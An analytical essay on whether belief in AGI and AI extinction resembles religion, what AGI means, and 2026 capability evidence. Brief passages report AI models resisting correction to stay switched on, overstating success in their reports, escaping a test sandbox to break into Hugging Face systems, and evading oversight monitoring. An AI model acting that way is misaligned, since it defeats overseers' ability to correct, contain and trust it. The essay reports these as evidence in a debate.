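Philosophers have rejected parts of this for reasons unrelated to religion. Roger Penrose thinks no computer could reproduce human thought, and John Searle thinks a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers replies that Penrose still regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so engineers might one day build another device that works the same way. He sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, since a system that merely acted superintelligent would still transform the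 world. The same reply can be made to Bender's octopus argument.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in an article on the IEET website, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but by degrees of "intelligence", which Chalmers provisionally assumes can be measured on one scale, so Pigliucci's complaint is still partly justified. Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries in a symposium on the paper, some of which engaged with the argument in detail.

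Technical criticism can also defeat an argument of this kind. In 1996 Yudkowsky supposed that computers double in speed after every two years of their designers' work. If the designers are computers, each doubling halves the time the next one takes. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out. He also thought hardware was the wrong thing to extrapolate, because researchers still lacked the right software. Yudkowsky has dropped the argument.

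The case for extinction by AI has its own premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) summarises the case before assessing its critics. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as when King Midas's wish turned his food to gold. Whatever its goal, a machine will be better able to achieve it by staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping the goal unchanged. It will therefore resist when people try to correct a wrong goal, and if it has improved itself to superintelligence, it will win.

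In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects that the second of these steps assumes a machine that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. His company's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He still thinks the danger is real, but for messier reasons. For example, a model might absorb science-fiction stories about machines that rebel and come to behave like those machines. Amodei sells AI, so he has an interest in finding the danger manageable, but readers can assess his point about models' motives without knowing that.

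The same essay accuses some people who warn about AI of thinking in a "quasi-religious way", and adds that prophecies of salvation are equally unhelpful. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". A pessimist can answer the point about narrow goals with evidence about how models behave, but can answer the charge of "quasi-religious" thinking only by changing tone.

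### What a debunking argument can prove

The best-known exchange about the religious charge began with a talk by Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer. According to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), he called the fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0", with a God that people build themselves. He also raised technical objections, including that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, couldn't talk a cat into a carrier. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, sorted the talk into eleven objections to the reasoning and eleven to how the idea looks from outside. It replied to the cat example that people are much easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail, and that a machine could pay someone to catch the cat.

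"Religion 2.0" belongs with the objections from outside. The usual way to turn it into a reason for disbelief is what philosophers call a debunking argument, which discredits a belief by explaining where it came from:

1. People believe that superintelligence is coming because they fear death and long for something greater than themselves.
2. That fear and longing would produce the belief whether or not superintelligence was coming.
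3. They have no other good reason for the belief.
4. So the belief is unjustified.

*The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), a *New Statesman* article, comes close to asserting the first premise. Its subheading attributes Yudkowsky's views to an "obsession with death" and a modern fear of "a techno-deity".

Even if every premise of the critique is true, its conclusion is about the people who believe in artificial general intelligence and leaves open what machines will do. Their belief could be poorly justified and still be true, just as it may be noon when a stopped clock reads noon.

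The third premise also matters a good deal, as a debunking of religion itself illustrates. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) describes the theory that evolution made people too quick to detect other minds, because missing a real enemy was far more dangerous for our ancestors than imagining one. When we hear leaves rustle, for example, we feel that somebody is there. The theory gives us good reason to distrust that feeling if it is our only evidence, but its unreliability hardly matters if we also find fresh footprints.

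Many believers in AGI have some evidence for their belief. Amodei bases his forecast on scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. He would have no such record if the systems had stopped improving, so the second premise doesn't fit him well. It is a much better fit for Kurzweil's certainty that his father will return.

A critic could make the weaker claim that people who long for AGI read too much into the evidence. This is plausible, but people can have motives for disbelief too. A translator may not want to hear that a machine will soon do her job, and a professor who has said for years that machines understand nothing may not want to be wrong.

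Yudkowsky himself thinks an idea's origins can matter. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), he discusses the chemist August Kekulé, who said he first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Later experiments confirmed the structure so thoroughly that the dream no longer matters. Without such evidence, Yudkowsky thinks people should consider where an idea came from. One of his rules is to be "extremely suspicious" if you still believe the early suggestions of a source you later rejected.

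The rule is awkward for Yudkowsky. He has disowned everything he wrote up to 2002, but he still believes in the intelligence explosion, which was central to that work. He could fairly reply that the idea came from Good and that he has since thought it through again. But the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for benzene's structure. So is the evidence for extinction, where MIRI accepts that people have to rely heavily on abstract argument because the decisive experiment is too dangerous. By Yudkowsky's own standard, it is more reasonable to ask about the motives of someone who predicts extinction than of someone who predicts that next year's models will write better code.

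### How much the resemblance should count

Almost anything can look religious to someone trying to see it that way. In *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist writers, looked for counterexamples. He found that medicine has white-robed priests, a yearly ritual and a long list of taboos. He found similar parallels in the practice of not stepping in front of buses, which has a commandment, holy places (crosswalks) and terrible punishments for sinners.

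He admits that this goes a little too far. Environmentalism strikes him as more religious than gun control, because people build friendships, art and an outlook around it. He would rather call such movements communities, since "religion" suggests blind faith, but he thinks their members, like those of religions, are in danger of taking evidence against the shared belief as an attack on themselves. This is a better criticism of AGI believers than calling them religious, because it predicts that people whose friends all expect AGI will be slower than others to notice signs that it isn't coming.

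The resemblance can still be weak evidence. MIRI accepts that people should lower their confidence in an idea that looks crankish. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, written by a student, expresses 95 percent confidence that predictions about AI parallel religious narratives and that this should make them less credible, but is uncertain by how much.

Probability theory gives a way to work it out, if we are willing to supply the numbers. The ones here are invented. Suppose somebody thinks a forecast of superintelligence is 50 percent likely to be true. Suppose also that such forecasts look religious 60 percent of the time when they are true and 80 percent of the time when they are false. Among 100 true forecasts and 100 false ones, 60 true and 80 false ones would look religious. The chance that a religious-looking forecast is true is therefore 60 out of 140:

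(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43

Noticing the resemblance lowers the belief from 50 percent to about 43 percent. The size of the drop depends on the ratio between the 60 and the 80. False forecasts would have to look religious nine times as often as true ones to lower the belief from 50 percent to 10 percent.

Nobody has measured the real ratio, and each side has a reason for its own guess. A machine that far surpassed humanity would be godlike in some respects, however drily it was described, so even a true forecast of one would sound religious. Critics can reply that such a machine might exist without resurrecting the dead or making the universe conscious, and that a forecast that adds those claims deserves more doubt.

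Geraci's four parallels aren't independent. A writer who wants to upload minds, for example, will nearly always think poorly of bodies as well. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the discount once for each parallel, which would reduce the belief to 24 percent.

Defenders add that the resemblance matters less once someone has examined the reasoning. A cough is a reason to suspect pneumonia, but a much weaker one after a clear X-ray. MIRI says that people who have heard someone's arguments have little reason to care whether that person looked like a crank. Defenders also argue that judging by appearances would count against anyone about to do something unprecedented. Norman Borlaug, whose wheat varieties helped to prevent famines, could not have persuaded a critic who judged this way that he would save a billion lives.

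This works only for people who can tell good arguments from bad ones. A participant in *The AI Messiah*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, admits that most people have been convinced by many arguments that turned out to be wrong, and may reasonably stop trusting the feeling of being convinced. The participant trusts the case for AI risk anyway, because the people working on it seem to reason more carefully than most believers in a coming apocalypse. But most of those believers probably thought they reasoned carefully too. The resemblance should still carry some weight for a reader who can't judge claims about machine learning, as should the fact that specialists such as Geoffrey Hinton take the danger seriously.

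### Campaigners, deadlines and the atomic bomb

Some defenders argue that the comparison with religion is a bad one because believers don't usually campaign against the arrival of their god. Some Christians pray for the Second Coming, whereas MIRI's statement *The Problem* calls human extinction "the default outcome" unless governments halt development of the technology.

This is a good objection to critics who say that the pessimists worship AI. It is weaker against the broader comparison, because religions contain disasters as well as gods, and in Thelot's pattern the disaster comes before the paradise. Some religions have also tried to hold off the end of the world, as Aztec priests did when they made human sacrifices to keep the sun moving.

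Defenders also say that an AGI forecast, unlike a prophecy, can be proved wrong when its deadline passes. Several have been, including two that Chalmers lists, Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky's of a singularity by 2021. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence by 2030, and Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by the same year. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, which now looks too cautious.

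Critics reply that prophets set dates too, and change them afterwards. The newsletter *no fun damentalism* gives the example of Harold Camping, an American broadcaster who predicted the Rapture for 21 May 2011. When nothing happened, he said that God's judgement had begun that day and that the world would end in October. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* accuses people who predict superintelligence of doing the same, saying that however wrong they are, "they just move".

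A missed date isn't in itself a sign of religion, since builders miss dates all the time. How people respond to the failure matters more. Camping claimed that his prediction had come true invisibly. Yudkowsky treated his bad forecast as a person should, marking his essay obsolete and giving up both the date and the argument from hardware trends behind it, years before 2021. But he kept believing in an intelligence explosion without that argument, and a sceptic may fairly ask what would change his mind.

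Some forecasts are also so heavily qualified that they can hardly fail. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one to two years away, or considerably further off. No event in 2028 could prove that wrong. He made a forecast that is easier to test when he wrote that if the present exponential trend continued, AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. That forecast will be wrong if the trend continues for another decade and people are still better at many things.

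Predictions of extinction are harder to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that evidence could refute. All three work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the question, but the complaint is serious. The title claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, can be refuted only if somebody builds superintelligence and people survive.

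Researchers can test parts of the reasoning before anyone builds a superintelligence. In 2017 MIRI listed five propositions and said that giving up any of them would make Cegłowski's view much more appealing. One was that machines can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent. Another was that self-improvement could double a machine's abilities in closer to weeks than years. Researchers can look for evidence on both by checking whether more capable models behave better and how much AI speeds up its own development. If the speed-up were small, the prediction of a sudden takeover would lose much of its support.

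Finally, defenders point to alarming forecasts that came true. A participant in *The AI Messiah* imagines a physicist in 1942 who warns that atomic weapons are coming and might end humanity, and a doctor in January 2020 who wants to lock down a province because of a new disease. Both would have sounded hysterical to many people. The critic who started the discussion replied that he meant a narrower class of claims, in which a godlike creature is coming, perhaps soon, and people will live in heaven if they prepare properly and perish if they don't. He said such claims are rarely correct.

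Geraci's inference from failed apocalypses also depends on the narrow class. Another participant called arguments over which class to use "base-rate tennis" and thought, rightly, it seems, that people would learn more from the details of each case.

In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and, by his own account, then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The year before, he had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, in which the bombs destroy the world's great cities and the survivors found a peaceful world state. That is roughly the plot of an apocalypse, with ruin followed by a perfected world. The bombs arrived in 1945, but there is still no world state. Wells was right about the part of his story that physics supported, and a critic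 of AGI might similarly expect very capable machines without the paradise.

These replies don't answer critics who use "myth" to mean an organising story. The critic in *The AI Messiah* said he wasn't trying to talk anyone out of thinking AGI dangerous. He only wanted believers to notice how messianic they sound to others. He can accept Chalmers's premises and still be right about that. But this claim alone gives legislators no reason to ignore a warning, and neither does the bad reputation of cults. Robert Oppenheimer later said that the first nuclear test had reminded him of a line from the Bhagavad Gita, and a scholar can ask why without doubting that the bomb went off.

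## Whether AGI names anything real

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

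Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts. Altman recently called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*.

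Hanna and Bender's first premise was that the term "AGI" is vague, and OpenAI's leaders now more or less agree. A critic would need further argument to show that there is no threshold for a machine to cross, or that no machine could have the abilities people mean by the term.

### Many definitions, one machine

The researchers who adopted the term wanted to distinguish their subject from other AI work more than they wanted to set a threshold for intelligence. By about 2000, people were calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence", so the group behind the 2007 book on AGI needed another name for its subject. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, says they considered "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence" before they took up Shane Legg's suggestion. A few years later, Mark Gubrud, a physicist they didn't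 know, joined one of their online discussions and said he had used the phrase in 1997. They confirmed that he had used it in a paper on military technology, which hardly anyone had noticed.

The term works fairly well as a contrast with narrow AI. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and level of intelligence as two separate dimensions. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word of a text takes grammar but also a good deal of knowledge about the world, so he thinks a machine that masters language gains a much broader ability along with it. If he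 is right, Astra did not cross the line into AGI in September, because language models had already crossed it by 2023.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks today's systems don't qualify. He told Musser that a truly intelligent machine would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would learn and reason much better. By this definition, Astra fails because of how it acquired its abilities, and a machine could do everybody's job without being AGI.

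François Chollet, who designs puzzle tests for AI, also defines intelligence by learning. He has said that AGI will be here when people can no longer invent tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. His latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into an unfamiliar environment without instructions, so it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent when the testers connected it the same way as other companies' models, and 99.9 percent when the connection preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96 percent of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. The organisation that runs the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

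The same model's score differs by 37 points between two ways of connecting it, so it is unclear how much of the score is due to the model itself. Other results depend on the success rate required. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 percent. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems without giving a success rate, though most employers would presumably want at least 80 percent.

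There are many older proposals for testing AGI. The Wozniak test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, so a machine without a body would fail, however good it was at physics. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's analyst complains that several of these tasks require superintelligence and that critics keep raising the standard. The AGI Society, part of the research community that adopted the term, concludes that no generally accepted test exists.

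Some people would rather judge AI by the standard we use for each other. In February 2026 a commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI had arrived, since nobody demands perfection from a person before crediting them with general intelligence. Salvaggio (2026) objected in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that this assumes functionalism, the theory that having a mind is a matter of what a system does. That is a good objection to anyone who says that Astra thinks, but it doesn't apply to definitions based on performance, and neither does Bender's octopus.

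Huxiu's commentator infers from this disagreement that AGI can't be here, because people would stop arguing if a machine had crossed the threshold. But people can go on arguing about a word while agreeing on the facts. Biologists know a great deal about viruses and still dispute whether they are alive. In *"The AI Con" Con*, the reviewer makes the same point against Bender and Hanna by imagining a defendant who tells the judge that he can't have committed murder because nobody agrees on its definition.

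The joke is fair, but it works because most killings are clear cases. Courts also have to decide the unclear ones, where the definition matters a lot. An expert quoted in Information Age declined to call Astra AGI, because "there is no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. Critics of the word have their strongest case when someone has to decide whether a particular machine is AGI and something depends on the answer.

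### The $100 billion test

For almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's several versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The only public definition was the wording in OpenAI's charter about "economically valuable work", and it is hard to imagine the two companies' lawyers agreeing on when a machine had met it.

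In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder adds that the agreement kept the condition about outperforming people at most commercially valuable work, so a profitable product alone would not have been enough. At the time OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

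The profit threshold came from OpenAI's obligations to investors, not from a theory of intelligence. OpenAI had capped what its early backers could earn, and the clause protected Microsoft's access until OpenAI could pay those backers in full. People who mocked the threshold partly missed that it is quite sensible as a term in an investment contract. It is still absurd as a definition of AGI, since a machine that cured every disease for free would not qualify.

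In October 2025 the companies replaced it with a procedure. OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. The panel would still have needed a definition of AGI to make its decision.

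The panel lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced that, under an amended agreement of 27 April 2026, its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

Two companies with billions of dollars depending on the definition of AGI first tried a sum of money, then a panel, and finally settled for fixed dates. This is better evidence against a usable threshold than any list of conflicting definitions. It doesn't show that machines lack general abilities, since something can be real but too vague to use in a contract. A landlord sets rent by date rather than by a tenant's career success for the same reason. The change also reduced the consequences of Brockman's announcement. A year earlier,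 declaring AGI would have started a formal process with large sums at stake, but by September it committed OpenAI to nothing.

### AGI as a goal for researchers

A vague word can still do harm if people organise their work around it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented this case at one of the main machine-learning conferences. The sixteen authors include people at Google and Hugging Face as well as academics, and one of them, Margaret Mitchell, also worked on the "stochastic parrots" paper. They describe six traps for anyone choosing research goals and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

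- Illusion of consensus: researchers who all say "AGI" seem to want the same thing when they don't.
- Bad science: a vague claim is hard to refute, so almost any result can count in its favour.
- Presumed neutrality: deciding which abilities count as intelligence is partly a value judgement, much like deciding what counts as health, but people present it as technical.
- Goal lottery: a goal can win through luck or money instead of merit.
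- Generality debt: developers who promise that a tool will do everything can put off deciding what it is for.
- Exclusion: a few companies with enormous computing power choose a goal that is supposed to serve everyone.

Their account of bad science is the most concrete. They cite researchers who credited a model with "imagination" for linking objects with their visual context. The everyday word makes the finding sound far larger than it is, and no experiment had compared what the model did with human imagination. They also think that machine-learning researchers often try things to see what works and then write up the results as though they had tested a hypothesis. It is very hard to say what result would have counted against the hypothesis that a system has moved closer to AGI.

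Generality has the same problem. The paper lists eight things the word can mean, including performing many different tasks, handling data unlike anything in training, and surprising people. A system could improve in one of these ways and get worse in another.

The authors illustrate the goal lottery with the history of deep learning, the method behind today's models. Researchers neglected it for decades, partly because influential people in the field disliked it, and returned to it when suitable chips happened to be available. The authors conclude that the field should spread its resources over many goals and methods in case the favourite is wrong. This is a good argument for variety, though the once-neglected method is the one the AGI companies have since bet on.

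Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that people disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and think such disagreement can be healthy. But they object to making AGI the one goal that unites the field. Researchers at Google DeepMind have offered a compromise called "levels of AGI", which grades systems much as engineers grade self-driving cars and separates how many things a system can do from how well it does them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that better definitions of this kind might avoid some of the traps. They still prefer to drop the goal because they think the public associations of "intelligence" will override any careful definition.

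If the field must have a single goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. This is a nicer aim than AGI but hardly more precise, and people disagree about it at least as much. The paper calls for democratic procedures to settle such disagreements, so most of the work of defining the goal remains.

Their argument does not require AGI to be impossible. Even if Astra can, as OpenAI claims, lay out a circuit board, format a legal contract and animate a car's transmission, researchers could still have spent the money on something better. But these results weaken the suggestion that aiming at generality leads to poor engineering, since one broad system now does many specific jobs that people used to build separate tools for.

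### Like a library, or like electricity

Other critics describe AI in terms that leave no special place for AGI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues compared large models with print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these help people use information that others have produced. The price of wheat condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about it into one number and loses most of the detail. A language model also loses detail when it condenses an enormous body of writing, which users can then draw on by asking questions.

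If this is right, asking when the model will become smarter than us is a bit like asking when the library will. The useful questions are the ones people asked about printing: whose writing goes in, what gets lost, who earns money from the result, and which institutions can keep it reliable. These remain good questions however capable the models are.

The comparison now works less well as a description of what the models can do. Models can prove theorems that aren't in any book, which a library can't do. Farrell and his co-authors could answer that markets also produce something no participant knew beforehand, the price. But developers now train models in large part by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for reaching correct answers and completing tasks, so the models do somewhat more than summarise what people have written.

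In *AI as Normal Technology*, from April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI to normal technologies such as electricity and the internet. They consider AI important, as those technologies are, but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They distinguish between inventing a method, making useful products with it, and adopting those products, which is much slower. When factories first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

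In a follow-up essay the next month, Narayanan and Kapoor said that AGI is therefore not a milestone. They saw little point in watching for its arrival, since no particular ability would suddenly transform the economy once a machine had it. Altman has since given this view some support. In Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*, he proposes that we agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and "didn't change the world that much", at least so far. He would rather discuss superintelligence, which he tentatively defines as a system that can do a better job than any person as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory. This definition is no easier to test than the old one, since people disagree about who was the best president.

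Huxiu reports a smaller example of the gap between ability and results. An AI running a San Francisco shop by itself fell behind on rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. Many new shops lose money, but these are odd mistakes for a system that can pass difficult exams.

Mathematics fits the theory worst. A computer-checked proof needs no factory, regulator or retrained workforce, so little slows its adoption, and mathematics changed very fast in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI could stop being a normal technology. In November 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. One was that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future, so they accept that the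 phrase could refer to something.

### What researchers expected in 2025 and what happened in 2026

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society. Its March 2025 report on the future of AI research stated that 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked for companies. In the same survey, 77 percent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

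*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, a Tech Policy Press article by a co-author of the north-star paper, combines the survey with that paper's argument. But anyone who says that AGI is too ill-defined to be a goal should hesitate to cite a poll on how to reach it, because the 475 respondents may each have had a different machine in mind.

The question was also narrower than people tend to remember, because it asked only about scaling up existing methods. A respondent could consistently have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI in five years from some new method. Later events don't settle even the narrow question. Astra looks like a product of both scaling and a new method, since it came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 chips, and was the first model whose training OpenAI supervised in significant part with other models. The 76 percent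 figure is a good record of what a group of mostly academic researchers thought in early 2025, but it shouldn't carry much weight now.

The strongest evidence of progress since then comes from mathematics. In November 2026 AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread, and a computer verified the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also describes a sixteen-year-old who was solving combinatorial conjectures from her laptop with her own AI pipeline. The article concludes that the singularity hasn't arrived, because human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to interpret the results.

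On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One concerns linear programming, which can be used to find, for example, the cheapest animal feed that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The AI found an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data. The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The AI disproved this, and the proof-checking program Lean verified the proof.

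Mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades or longer, so the answers can't have been in the training data. But models of the same kind do much worse at some less famous work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reported that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the September model, averaged 65 percent of that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre, though. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, struggled to identify the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

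In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October, Epoch AI had set models the harder challenge of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both wrote reports that overstated their success. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task. These results are evidence against an early start to Good's intelligence explosion.

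One likely reason for the difference is that a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so a system can try thousands of ideas and discard the failures. There is no comparably easy way to check whether a report has missed the point. No single threshold for AGI fits these results very well. By the charter's definition, AGI has probably not arrived, because a machine that fails to meet one small employer's standard on any of its tasks is unlikely to outperform people at most valuable work. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, it arrived years ago. Someone who knows the results in detail learns nothing more from being told whether Astra "is AGI".

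### Three alleged fallacies

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further than the critics of the definition. He once called AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". His 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, *Artificial General Intelligence: The Illusion That Distorts and Distracts Digital Governance*, traces the illusion to three fallacies. The first is that machine intelligence can be general, or without limit. The second is that machines will develop goals, desires and a wish to survive like our own. The third is that superior intelligence would give a machine unlimited physical power.

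The first of these treats unlimited intelligence and general intelligence as the same thing, and the events of 2026 have shown that they are different. No machine has unlimited intelligence, and perhaps none could. But "general" need only mean able to do many kinds of things, and the models plainly are general in that sense. Critics were wrong to describe them as good only at continuing text and therefore of little use for anything else. *"The AI Con" Con* was right that Bender and Hanna's picture fits the models of 2020. The reviewer objects in particular to their phrase "souped-up autocomplete", because it describes how a model produces each word and ignores the abilities that reinforcement learning adds.

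The review quickly became outdated, in a way that strengthens its argument. It said AI was kept out of most jobs because it couldn't act in the physical world, use a mouse well, or do long tasks. Astra works directly inside other software and can work alone for hours, so only the first obstacle remains largely unchanged. Still, the reviewer moves too quickly from the claim that AI can do much more than the critics think to the expectation that it will soon do most jobs better than people. Epoch AI's results are a reason for more caution.

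The charge of anthropomorphism is fair against people who picture a resentful robot, but it doesn't apply to the usual argument for danger, which doesn't assume that a machine wants anything in the way we do. A system can do something its makers tried to prevent without having any feelings about it. There is now some evidence about how AI models behave. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than OpenAI would like in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

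Mueller's third fallacy matters most to the idea of a robot god. A mind in a data centre wouldn't be omnipotent, because it would need electricity, equipment, money and people's cooperation. Thinking faster also wouldn't remove every delay. If doctors need to know whether a drug still works after five years, someone has to wait five years. November's proofs don't show that AGI could overcome these limits, because mathematics is the field where thought alone can achieve the most. People who expect AGI to abolish death or wake up the universe therefore need to support that claim with arguments from physics and biology.

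Fear of AI doesn't depend on its being omnipotent, since many dictators with ordinary human abilities have done enormous damage. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That power is far from unlimited, but it is enough to make the danger a practical question about what such a system can reach and who can stop it, which the definition of AGI doesn't help to answer.

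## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI systems and the companies behind them already do, such as biased decisions, surveillance and bad working conditions. This objection, known as the distraction hypothesis, doesn't depend on what AGI means. It became prominent in the summer of 2023, after hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and Hanna and Bender made the same complaint in *Scientific American*.

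The complaint is still common. In September 2026, after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown in AI development, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) described such talk as "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Two months later, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in an interview for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that he has "1,000 other things" on his mind, including what AI will do to jobs.

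Critics who talk about distraction may be making any of three claims:

- Individual concern: people who read about extinction worry less about present harms.
- Public attention: newspapers and the public spend less time on present harms because extinction takes up the time.
- Institutional priorities: funders, researchers and lawmakers give present harms less money, expertise and legislation than they otherwise would.

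Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Evidence about individuals can't settle this claim about institutions, because a government could cut its research on bias even if voters stayed just as worried about it.

### Three experiments with headlines

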